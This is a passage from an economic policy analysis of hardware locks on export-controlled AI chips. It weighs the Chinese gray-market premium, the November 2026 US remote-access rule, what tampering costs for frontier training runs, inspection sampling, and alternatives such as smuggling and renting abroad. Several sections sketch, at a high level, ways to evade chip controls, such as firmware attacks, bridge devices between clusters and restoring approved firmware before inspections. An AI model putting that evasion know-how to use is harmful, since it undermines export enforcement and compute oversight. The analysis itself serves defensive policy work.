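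The premium partly compensates smugglers for these risks. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so most of the legal risk is outside the country. Gamers Nexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) found traders in China who treated the chip trade as an ordinary market.

The Chinese government has contributed to the scarcity. In January 2026, Chinese customs officers were holding H200 chips at the border after Washington had approved their export. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* describes how this pushed buyers toward smugglers. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), Chinese authorities still had not let domestic AI companies buy the US-approved chips as of June. If Beijing allowed these purchases, the premium could fall without any change in US policy.

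Demand was growing as well. Reuters cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that Chinese models' share of global token use had risen from 5 percent to 32 percent in the year to March 2026. Chinese companies could meet some of that demand by renting chips abroad, but by early November Nvidia was making this harder. Downing reports that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese customers. Such limits make buying a smuggled server more attractive, which may help explain why the price had reached $2.8 million even before the US government announced its own restrictions on remote access a week later.

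Nvidia refuses to support or repair smuggled systems, which pushes the premium down because a buyer gets less than an American customer would. Independent repair shops in China make up for some of this. Gamers Nexus visited shops that salvage parts from dead boards and modify cards to hold more memory than Nvidia's own versions.

### Would anyone pay $3 million?

The November figures are asking prices, and nobody has verified a sale at that level. Sellers often require a deposit before a buyer can see the server, so some listings could be scams. B300s do reach Chinese users, however. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports one case.

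Rents offer a rough check on whether the price makes sense. A $3 million server costs $375,000 per chip. Suppose the buyer rents the chips out 80 percent of the time for five years and pays $8,400 a year per chip in running costs, as assumed earlier for a B200. The buyer would need to charge about $11.90 an hour per chip to break even, somewhat more than the highest B300 rent published in late November. If the chips were rented out for only three years, the buyer would need $19 an hour. A company that had to match US rents would lose money in either case, but a developer with no other way to get B300s might accept the server's price.

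The same check makes the April price look high. Reuters reported that rents in China had reached 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. If that was for an eight-chip server, the rent was about $4.65 per chip per hour. Silicon Data's index implies a US spot rent of about $5.40 in May for the less powerful B200. So a B300 server cost 82 percent more to buy in China than in the United States, while renting one seems to have cost no more. The option of renting abroad probably held Chinese rents down. James reports that by June, rents in China had matched or passed US rents.

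Even a genuine $3 million sale would only show what one buyer was willing to pay. If smugglers can deliver 100 servers a month, the price settles near what the 100th most eager buyer will pay, and the 1,000th might pay much less. Multiplying the premium by a large fleet therefore exaggerates the fleet's value. A premium of $306,000 per chip, which assumes a US price of $550,000 per server, would total $3.1 billion for 10,000 chips. If selling that many chips pushed the price back to June's level, the total premium would be about $690 million.

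Most smuggling also took place when premiums were far lower. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, before the price of a B300 server had doubled.

### What a buyer would pay to bypass a lock

Now suppose that every exported chip carries a lock that stops it from working in China. Let U be the price there of a chip that works, and W the price of an identical chip that is still locked. The most a buyer would pay for a bypass is

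U − W,

because at any higher price it would be cheaper to buy a chip that already works. The gray-market premium is U − A, where A is the price in the United States. The two are equal only if W = A, meaning that a locked chip costs as much in China as an ordinary one costs in America.

That could happen if the US government trusted the lock enough to allow sales to China. A Chinese company could then buy locked chips legally at close to the US price, perhaps for limited uses, and would gain roughly the premium by unlocking them. If selling locked chips to China remained illegal, someone would still have to smuggle them, and that cost would raise W and leave less to spend on the bypass.

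The next table uses the $3 million quote, or $375,000 per chip, and a US price of $69,000 per chip. The $100,000 smuggling cost and the 5 percent discount are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Price of an unlocked chip | Price of a locked chip | Most a bypass is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked chips are sold legally in China | $375,000 | $69,000 | $306,000 |
| Smuggling a locked chip costs $100,000 | $375,000 | $169,000 | $206,000 |
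| The holder already has a locked chip that nobody will buy | $375,000 | $0 | $375,000 |
| The chip works in China but reports its location, so buyers want 5 percent off | $375,000 | $356,000 | $19,000 |

The gray-market premium is a poor measure of the value of faking a location report, because that value comes mostly from avoiding seizure or prosecution. The smuggler may care more about avoiding these than the user does, since a truthful report could lead investigators to the company that diverted the chip.

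The price of an unlocked chip would also change once locks became universal. Unlocked chips already in China would be the only ones that worked without a bypass, so their price would probably rise, as the price of old A100s did when new chips became scarce, and today's premium would underestimate what unlocking a chip is worth. If a cheap bypass then spread, working chips would become plentiful again and the price would fall toward the cost of a locked chip plus the cost of unlocking it. The first sellers of a bypass might collect close to the full premium, but later sellers would have to compete, and the bypass might eventually be distributed as a download, as it was for Nvidia's mining-limited graphics cards.

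### How much the answer changed in a year

The premium fits best when buyers can get locked chips at the US price, but even then any calculation based on it would be unstable. The table below shows this by using the premium as the unlocked value in the earlier profit formula. It again assumes that one attempt in ten ruins a chip and that replacing the chip costs the US price at the time. For June, it uses Reuters' US price of $550,000.

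| Date | Premium per chip | Per-chip cost that makes tampering unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $9,000 | $1,800 |
| April 2026 | $56,000 | $44,000 |
| June 2026 | $69,000 | $55,000 |
| Late November 2026 | $306,000 | $269,000 |

In late 2025, an attack costing $2,000 per chip would have lost money at any scale. By late November 2026, the same attack would have repaid a $20 million development cost after 75 chips, which fit in ten servers. Even if buyers actually pay only half the November asking price, the premium would be about $119,000 per chip and the threshold would be about $100,000, still more than 50 times the late-2025 threshold.

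A chipmaker that chose its tamper protection based on the 2025 premium would have made a serious mistake, because enforcement that makes smuggling harder also makes a successful bypass worth more.

### The B300s offered for resale in November

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule limiting Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, effective three days later. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting, says sellers were offering thousands of B300s within a week. The chips had been intended for data centers that rent to Chinese customers. Jack Duhamel, president of the chip marketplace GPU Mart, attributed the surge to the rule and said one seller had cited it as the reason for selling. Data centers in Asia were also trying to rent spare capacity to American customers, and rental prices there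 had dipped.

The rule should lower the price of a B300 outside China, where owners have lost customers, and raise it inside China, which widens the gap that smugglers can exploit. The change in China has been modest so far. The quotes of $3 million to $3.4 million are 7 to 21 percent above the price reported before the rule, and two sellers' asking prices could easily differ by that much on the same day.

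If the surplus chips reach China, the premium should shrink. A thousand B300s would fill only 125 servers, but several thousand extra chips might be a substantial addition to a market in which each server costs millions of dollars. A return to June's price of $1.1 million per server would cut the premium by about $238,000 per chip. Some chips may go elsewhere. *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (Amir, 2026) reports that one reseller was offering them to Russian buyers.

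The high premium is already attracting supply from farther away. In December the Financial Times reported that smugglers were buying Nvidia chips through Britain, France, Germany and Denmark and sending them to Hong Kong and mainland China, according to Ticinonews' *Chip Nvidia, il contrabbando verso la Cina passerebbe dall'Europa*. As long as unlocked chips can still get through by such routes, anyone selling bypasses has to compete with smugglers whose chips don't need them.

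## How does the sum change for a frontier training run?

A frontier training run, which produces a model at or near the leading edge, uses hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing. Spending $20 million to develop a way around the chips' controls adds only a few percent to that, so a high one-time cost can't protect a large cluster by itself. The labor needed for each chip matters much more. If tampering takes ten hours per chip, 100 technicians would need five years to tamper with 100,000 chips. With a firmware attack that works over the network, a few people might finish in a day.

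### Why a run is more than many rented hours

A cloud company can earn money from each unlocked chip separately, but a training run needs thousands of chips at once. Developers split the model and its training data across the chips, and at each step the chips exchange results before they continue. One slow chip delays the others, and one that stops can interrupt the whole run.

The value of unlocked chips therefore doesn't rise steadily with their number. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train. Running continuously, 100,000 H100s would take 102 days to do this. With 10,000, it would take 2.8 years, and the model would be badly out of date by the end. Someone with only 10,000 unlocked chips could rent them out or run experiments, but wouldn't get close to a frontier model.

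It also matters which chips work. If one attempt in ten ruins a chip, only 43 percent of eight-chip servers will have all eight working afterward, and about one in 2,000 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks will be intact. A half-unlocked cluster could be useless for training until technicians have separated the working chips from the rest and rebuilt the servers. After that, 50,000 chips could do the work of 100,000 in twice the time.

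Ordinary rents may understate what such a cluster is worth. According to Anthropic's stock market filing, short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year commitments, but the company still bought $5 billion of it in the third quarter of 2026 (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A developer in that position would pay extra for a large cluster that is already built and wired, even if someone has to unlock it first.

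### What a frontier run costs

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million. It got the same median from two methods, one using rental prices of about $2 per H100-hour and the other using electricity plus the value the chips lost during the run. Both methods use the same count of chip-hours, which relies on vague public statements by xAI, so their agreement supports the estimate less than agreement between independent methods would. At the late November 2026 price of roughly $3 per H100-hour, the run would cost about $740 million.

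OpenAI's training run for GPT-4.5 was probably of similar size. Epoch AI estimates that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. With 70,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour, it would have cost about $400 million.

Leading runs in 2026 probably cost more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, which would put a run one year after Grok 4 at about $1.7 billion. But Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier* shows the cost of the most expensive run growing only about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, while growth of 3.5-fold a year would have produced a 43-fold rise in three years. The chart covers only some models, so it may be missing the most expensive recent ones. A range of $500 million to $2 billion seems reasonable for now.

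These figures cover only the final run, which produces the released model. Developers spend much more on experiments, synthetic training data and models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 percent.

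An attacker who also had to run the experiments would need the cluster for much longer. If experiments take the same share of chip-hours as they do of spending, a Grok 4-sized run and its experiments would occupy 100,000 H100s for almost three years at OpenAI's share, or about 15 months at MiniMax's. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can skip some experiments by learning from the leaders, though Z.ai's low share doesn't fit that explanation. Many experiments also run on small groups of chips, so a limit on cluster size might allow them without any tampering.

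A frontier training run also needs researchers, whom unlocked chips don't provide. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025, $2.7 billion on serving customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. In an older study, Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing a frontier model.

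Buying the hardware costs far more than using it for one run. At $40,000 each, 100,000 chips cost $4 billion, excluding buildings and networking. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion. Someone who already owns a locked cluster has spent that money whether or not they tamper with the chips, so the price mainly indicates how rich they are.

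### A $20 million break is a small expense

A one-time cost of $20 million is about 3 percent of a $740 million run. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI puts its compute and infrastructure spending in the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. Both totals include the cost of serving customers. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $20 million in less than five hours.

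Tampering could be worthwhile even if it cost $1 billion. That is more than the Grok 4 run would cost at current rental prices, but the cluster could still be used after the run ended. Renting 100,000 H100s for a full year at $3 an hour each would cost $2.6 billion. The finished model may also be worth far more to a government than the compute used to train it.

Ruined chips could cost the attacker more than developing the attack. To get 100,000 working chips when one attempt in ten fails, the attacker has to start with about 111,000 and destroy about 11,000. At $40,000 each, that is a loss of about $444 million, or 22 times the development cost. A firmware attack that damages no chips avoids this loss.

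### Ten hours on every chip

Suppose a known attack takes ten hours of skilled work per chip. Tampering with a fleet of 100,000 chips then takes a million hours. A technician works about 2,000 hours a year, so 100 technicians would need five years. At $100 an hour, the labor costs $100 million, or $1,000 per chip. Anyone training a frontier model can afford that, so the main obstacle is the delay.

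More technicians would shorten the delay without increasing the total hours of work. The last column of the table shows how many technicians the attacker would need to finish in three months.

| Work per chip | Total hours | Time for 100 technicians | Technicians needed to finish in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1,000,000 | 5 years | 2,000 |
| 1 hour | 100,000 | 6 months | 200 |
| 10 minutes | 16,700 | 1 month | 34 |

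A remote attack doesn't fit in the table because nobody has to handle the chips. If an altered firmware update takes five minutes and can be installed on 1,000 chips at a time, the whole fleet takes a little over eight hours. Operators already have tools for updating firmware on large fleets. At the other extreme, attacks on silicon require someone to handle each chip and a scarce machine for every chip being worked on.

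Five years somewhat overstates the delay, since the attacker can start training before the last chip is unlocked. With 100 technicians unlocking 20,000 chips a year, the quickest plan for a Grok 4-sized run is to stop at about 24,000 chips and train on those. Unlocking and training would take about 14 months each, or 2.4 years in total. Adding each chip to the run as soon as it was unlocked would cut the total to 1.7 years, though resizing a run that often would be awkward. Newer chips would also shorten the delay. A B200 has a little over twice the peak speed of an H100, so about 44,000 B200s could replace the 100,000 H100s, and the technicians could unlock them in 2.2 years.

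Those delays would still be serious for anyone trying to keep up. At the fivefold yearly growth mentioned earlier, the computation behind a frontier model would increase 15-fold in 1.7 years and more than 45-fold in 2.4 years. A cluster of 100,000 H100s is also no longer especially large. Epoch AI estimates that the biggest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At ten hours per chip, 100 technicians would need 75 years to tamper with that many H100s. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s across all its work at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

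### Breakdowns and leaks

Chips fail during long runs, and the attacker has to unlock the replacements as well. The research cluster mentioned earlier replaced 0.82 percent of its H100s a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would lose 820 chips a year. If each replacement took ten hours to unlock, four or five technicians could keep up.

Tampering that made chips less reliable would be a much bigger problem. If altered chips lasted five years on average and failed at random, a fleet of 100,000 would lose about 55 a day, or one every 26 minutes. Developers regularly save a run's progress and restart from the last save after a failure. But if each restart took ten minutes, the cluster would spend more than a third of its time recovering. An attack that is good enough for renting out single chips might therefore be too damaging for a frontier run.

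Chip failures also complicate the defender's job. O'Gara and colleagues describe a "fixed set" control, in which each chip communicates only with a preassigned group. Chips in large clusters break fairly often, so the control needs a way to admit replacements, and an attacker could try to use it to add unauthorized chips.

A large workforce is also hard to keep quiet. If each person who knows about the tampering has a 1-in-1,000 chance of exposing it, the chance that someone does is 0.5 percent with five people, about 10 percent with 100 technicians, and 86 percent with the 2,000 needed to finish in three months. The 1-in-1,000 figure is a guess, and employees in a country whose government supports the project may have nobody to tell. But a private company that hired more technicians to shorten the delay could find the tampering very hard to keep secret.

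### Inspecting 1 percent of the chips

An inspector doesn't need to examine the whole fleet. Suppose a share f of the chips have been altered, and a test spots an altered chip with probability p. If the inspector tests n chips at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − fp)^n.

A 1 percent sample of a 100,000-chip fleet is 1,000 chips. If the attacker has altered every chip, even a test that detects only 1 in 100 altered chips will almost certainly catch at least one.

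| Altered chips, out of 100,000 | Chance that a test spots an altered chip | Chance of catching at least one in 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 99.996% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.996% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% |
| 10 | 100% | 10% |

Inspection takes far less labor than tampering. Testing 1,000 chips at one hour each takes 1,000 hours, while altering the whole fleet at ten hours per chip takes a million. In the earlier example, tampering became unprofitable once the chance of getting caught passed two-thirds, provided the chips were confiscated before they earned anything. Sampling can easily raise the chance of detection above that level if the attacker has to alter most of the fleet.

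The calculation holds only if the inspector has a complete list of the chips and chooses from it without interference. If the holder can hide a building or swap in clean chips, the sample is worthless. The tests also have to fail independently. If the inspector doesn't know how to detect a tampering method, all 1,000 tests will miss it. Firmware attacks are a particular worry because the holder might restore the approved firmware before the visit. False alarms matter too, since a test that wrongly flags one clean chip in 1,000 will flag an average of about one chip per visit to an honest operator.

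Timing matters more for training than for rental. A 102-day run could start and finish between two annual inspections. The inspector might then confiscate the chips, but the attacker could already have copied the model elsewhere. Inspections every three months would always catch a run of that length in progress.

### Training on smaller groups of chips

Distributed training spreads one run across several groups of chips, with slower links between the groups. It could let an attacker use scattered clusters or get around a limit on how many chips may connect.

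The difficulty is the amount of data the groups have to exchange. For a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), sending one two-byte update per parameter means moving 2 terabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second line. If the groups did this after every ten-second training step, they would spend 94 percent of their time waiting. Exchanging updates only once every 500 steps would cut that to about 3 percent. But the groups' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computing.

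The main uncertainty is how much less useful small, separate groups of chips would be for a frontier run. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues noted that most runs took place in a single data center or campus, and treated decentralized training as a problem that could grow as the techniques improved. They also reported that developers were strongly interested in combining separate clusters. Epoch AI expects that developers may spread training across more clusters if they can't keep making runs longer. But a leading company can lay fast private lines between its own sites, so its success would be weak evidence that an attacker could do the same with ordinary connections between small, hidden groups of chips.

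Distributed training helps most against limits on networking. If getting around such a limit this way takes 30 percent more computing, a $740 million run costs about $220 million more, so defeating the limit on 100,000 chips is worth at most $2,200 per chip. If the techniques for distributed training improve, the limit will become less useful and also less worth attacking. O'Gara and colleagues expect distributed training to have less effect on licensing and location checks, because each chip needs a license wherever it is. Distributed training would make runs harder to notice, however. Ansari reports that software for recognizing AI training becomes less accurate when the work is spread across several providers.

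An attacker might also combine distributed training with a small amount of tampering. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could act as bridges, passing updates between clusters that are supposed to be separate. If a control limited groups to 1,000 chips, an attacker with 100,000 chips might need only one bridge per group, or 100 altered chips. One technician spending ten hours on each could alter them all in six months. Testing a random 1 percent of the chips would miss every altered one 37 percent of the time, even with a perfect test. If the limit were 10,000 chips per group, the attacker might need only ten bridges, and the same sample would miss them all 90 percent of the time. An inspector who expects this kind of attack should concentrate on the equipment that connects each group to the outside.

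## What could the attacker do instead of tampering?

A buyer who wants computing power can rent it abroad, buy smuggled chips without locks, buy weaker chips under license, or make do with Chinese or older chips. The cheapest of these options limits what tampering is worth, because no rational buyer would pay more to get the same compute from a locked chip. Until November 2026, Chinese developers could rent large numbers of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia at market prices. A new US rule has blocked most of these rentals, which makes breaking a lock more valuable.

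### The argument and its premises

The argument rests on four premises:

1. The buyer wants working compute and doesn't care where it comes from.
2. The cheapest other route costs R per chip, including running costs and legal risk.
3. Buying and running a locked chip costs B, before any tampering.
4. The other route can supply as many chips as the buyer wants.

If all four hold, the buyer will pay at most R − B per chip for tampering, including each chip's share of the one-time cost. If tampering costs more than that, the buyer takes the other route and gets the same amount of compute, so strengthening the lock further doesn't reduce the compute they end up with.

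Suppose a Chinese developer needs a B300 for three years. Renting one abroad at $8 an hour costs $210,000. Buying a locked B300 legally at the US price costs $69,000, and running it costs about $25,000 at the rates assumed earlier. Bypassing the lock is therefore worth at most $116,000 to the developer. It would tamper if that cost $50,000 per chip, but it would rent if tampering cost $120,000 or even $1 million.

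The first premise is roughly true of a company that wants to train a commercial model, but less true of anyone who wouldn't trust a foreign compute provider with their work. The fourth premise is the weakest, because every real alternative to tampering has limited capacity.

### Renting abroad

Renting compute abroad was legal for years. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that export rules didn't cover selling computing capacity through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014. An Nvidia chip could sit in Malaysia "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", as the investor Stephen Wu put it in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

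Nvidia began restricting this business shortly before the government did. In early November 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had told its cloud partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers. According to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), Nvidia's sales staff passed on the requirement verbally, and it applied only to new contracts. Under this quota, a cloud company with 10,000 B200s could still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese firms.

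### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its remote access rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Under the main provision, exporters now need a license to supply advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if they know it will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. The full text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), provides for case-by-case review, so this is not a complete ban. It also requires data centers and exporters to investigate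 their customers' direct and indirect owners, because a company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000. The threshold is therefore around 750 H100s or 330 B200s. The cloud company with 10,000 B200s can now rent only about 3 percent of them to Chinese firms without a license, compared with 49 percent under Nvidia's quota.

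A Grok 4-sized training run would take 37 years on 750 H100s. A developer could try to rent 750 in each of 133 data centers, but the rule adds together sites that share work over a network, so training one model across all of them would probably make them count as one site.

The rule also covers data centers that change customers later. If an operator imports chips for a Malaysian bank and then rents them to a Chinese developer, the operator needs a license at that point, even if it bought the chips secondhand. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

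A separate provision requires a license to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. The bureau considers the risk of smuggling through these five countries higher than usual. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. The rule also tightens checks on factories that make advanced chips for designers in restricted countries, and it formally repeals the Biden administration's worldwide licensing plan, which the government never enforced.

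| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| December 21, 2026 | Grace period ends for qualifying shipments that were already on their way |
| January 19, 2027 | Public comments close |
| February 17, 2027 | Data centers that already served Chinese firms above the threshold must have a license or stop |

Strictly speaking, the rule restricts the supply and use of the hardware, though AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes it as treating remote access as an export. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that a bill that has passed the House would extend export controls to remote access itself.

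### What happened in the first weeks

Suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. By November 26, sellers of Nvidia chips were telling neoclouds they would not supply them if they rented any capacity to Chinese companies, according to CNBC reporting cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Stan adds that Nvidia has reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

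SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If all of that were for renting B300s at $8 an hour each, it would pay for 60,000 for three years. The actual number could be quite different, since the contracts may cover other chips and services, but renting could clearly have supplied enough compute for frontier training.

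The loss of Chinese customers has made chips cheaper for everyone else. B300 rental prices fell about 7 percent in a month, according to Stan. China has threatened countermeasures.

It is too early to say how completely the rule will close the route. The February deadline is still ahead, nobody knows how many licenses the bureau will grant, and customers may hide their ownership. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that at least two Nvidia customers based in California have Chinese owners. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may move their training back to China and run only finished models abroad. That would increase demand for chips inside China, including chips that someone would first have to unlock.

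### Smuggling chips that have no lock

Smuggled chips are the closest substitute for unlocked ones, but a B300 cost $375,000 or more in late November 2026.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that, according to SemiAnalysis' data, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If these were all H100s, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, as assumed earlier, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.1 million chips. If they were all B200s, at 2 kilowatts each, it would be 750,000 chips, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. SemiAnalysis' figure therefore implies substantially more computing power than Epoch AI's, though it may also include chips that arrived in 2026.

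Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models. This is weaker evidence of smuggling, because a developer could have rented the chips abroad. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had used thousands of chips that smugglers took apart overseas and carried into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and called the idea far-fetched.

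Prosecutions have covered only a small part of the trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the Texas company Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. The charges against Super Micro's co-founder and other employees involve about $2.5 billion of servers. At $38,000 to $62,500 per chip, those servers would hold 40,000 to 66,000 chips, less than a tenth of SemiAnalysis' total.

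Enforcement cases also move slowly. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026, by which time a chip diverted in 2024 could have brought in two years' rent.

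### Chips sold under license

A Chinese company can also buy Nvidia's H200, an older chip with the same processor as the H100 and more memory. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would deny licenses for certain chips and began reviewing applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The conditions are demanding, since an outside laboratory has to check every shipment and the applicant has to list remote users from China and seven other places.

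The US government also takes 25 percent of the sales revenue. If an H200 would otherwise sell for $38,000 and Nvidia passed the whole charge on to buyers, the price would be about $51,000. That is much better value than a smuggled B300, even though it takes more than two H200s to match a B300's speed.

Beijing has restricted this route as much as Washington has. In late 2025 it banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, and in November 2026 it was reportedly still reluctant to let companies buy H200s. Built-in controls could make it more reluctant. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over claims that its H20 chip could reveal its location or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had any back door. A chip sold with an openly disclosed lock would justify the regulators'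 suspicion, and if Beijing kept such chips out, Chinese companies would have fewer of them to tamper with.

### Chinese-made and older chips

Huawei's Ascend 910C is the best-documented Chinese alternative. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that a system of 384 of these chips cost about $8 million, or $21,000 per chip. Each has roughly 80 percent of an H100's peak speed, so matching the peak speed of one H100 cost about $26,000.

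Production is the main obstacle. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies a higher 2025 figure than Kessler's. Even if Huawei met its target, a year's output would be equivalent to 480,000 H100s. OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

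Some of Huawei's supply also came from a stockpile it can't easily replace. CSIS says Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. Each 910C combines two processor chips, so the stockpile is enough for at most about a million accelerators.

Older Nvidia chips already in China, such as the A100, have no locks either. Matching an H100's peak speed takes about three A100s, which cost roughly $34,000 in total at June's black-market price of about $11,000 each. The attacker would also have to house and connect about three times as many chips.

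The next table puts all the routes on the same scale, counting a B200 or B300 as 2.3 H100s.

| Route | Price of one H100's worth of computing | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Renting abroad | $26,000–36,000 a year | About 750 H100s per data center without a license |
| Smuggled B300s | $160,000–185,000 in November 2026 | Hundreds of thousands of H100s' worth of all smuggled chips by the end of 2025 |
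| H200s under license | About $51,000 | Small while Beijing discourages purchases |
| Huawei 910C | About $26,000 in 2025 | 480,000 H100s' worth planned for 2026 |
| Used A100s in China | About $34,000 in June 2026 | Only the existing stock |

These prices are per unit of peak speed, which overstates how useful the A100 and the 910C are in practice. Much AI software is written for Nvidia chips, and newer Nvidia chips are better at the low-precision arithmetic that developers increasingly use. Even so, a sixfold price difference between a smuggled B300 and a Huawei chip would not last if buyers could get as many Huawei chips as they wanted. The cheaper options appear to be in short supply, or unsuitable for the buyers who pay smugglers' prices.

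### Closing a cheap route makes tampering more valuable

The developer in the earlier example needs a B300 for three years. When it could rent one abroad for $210,000, bypassing the lock was worth at most $116,000. If it can no longer rent, and its only other option is to pay a smuggler $375,000 for a B300, bypassing the lock would be worth up to $306,000.

| Cost of tampering per chip | If the developer can rent abroad | If it can't |
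|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | It tampers | It tampers |
| $150,000 | It rents | It tampers |
| $350,000 | It rents | It buys a smuggled chip |

The developer with the $150,000 lock is the worrying case because the lock was strong enough in October but too weak in December, although neither the chip nor the attack had changed. A government that closes the rental market therefore needs stronger locks than one that leaves it open, or it will lose some of the benefit of closing it.

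The government still has reason to close the rental market. If tampering costs $150,000 per chip, closing the market raises the developer's total cost from $210,000 to about $244,000, and the developer has to find someone who can carry out the attack. The gain is smaller than it would be if the lock held.

The developer could also go without the compute. If three years of using a B300 are worth only $200,000 to the developer, it won't buy one from a smuggler for $375,000, and bypassing the lock is worth at most $106,000.

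### Why the limit may not hold

The cheapest alternative limits the value of tampering only until its supply runs out. Suppose a developer wants 100,000 H100s' worth of computing and can get half of it from Huawei and licensed H200s at no more than $51,000 per H100-equivalent. The other half would have to come from smugglers at $160,000. If locked H100-class chips cost $40,000 and running costs are the same for every route, tampering saves the developer at most $11,000 per chip on the first half and $120,000 per chip on the second. An attack that cost $1 billion to develop and $10,000 per chip to apply would save a net $4.5 billion on the second half alone, even though it would look unprofitable if compared only with the price of a licensed H200.

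Developers do combine routes. CSIS says DeepSeek built its models with smuggled hardware, legal imports and chips it bought before the controls. So an estimate of how much a lock has to withstand should start with the last chips a large buyer needs.

Routes can also close at the same time. Chips have been both rented in Malaysia and Singapore and smuggled through them, so one license requirement affects both routes. Nvidia's quota, the remote-access rule and the sellers' refusals all came within a month. A chipmaker that relied on the rental market to keep tampering unattractive would have had no time to respond. Tamper protection that looks excessive while other routes are open is partly there in case they close.

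Older chips, by contrast, become a less useful alternative over time, because locks apply only to chips made after their introduction. If the world's installed AI computing capacity doubled every year and every new chip had a lock, chips without locks would provide half of that capacity after one year, but only about 6 percent after four. Early on, many buyers could avoid the lock by using older chips. The incentive to tamper would grow as those chips' share of the total fell, so a lock that nobody attacked in its first two years might not have been worth attacking yet.

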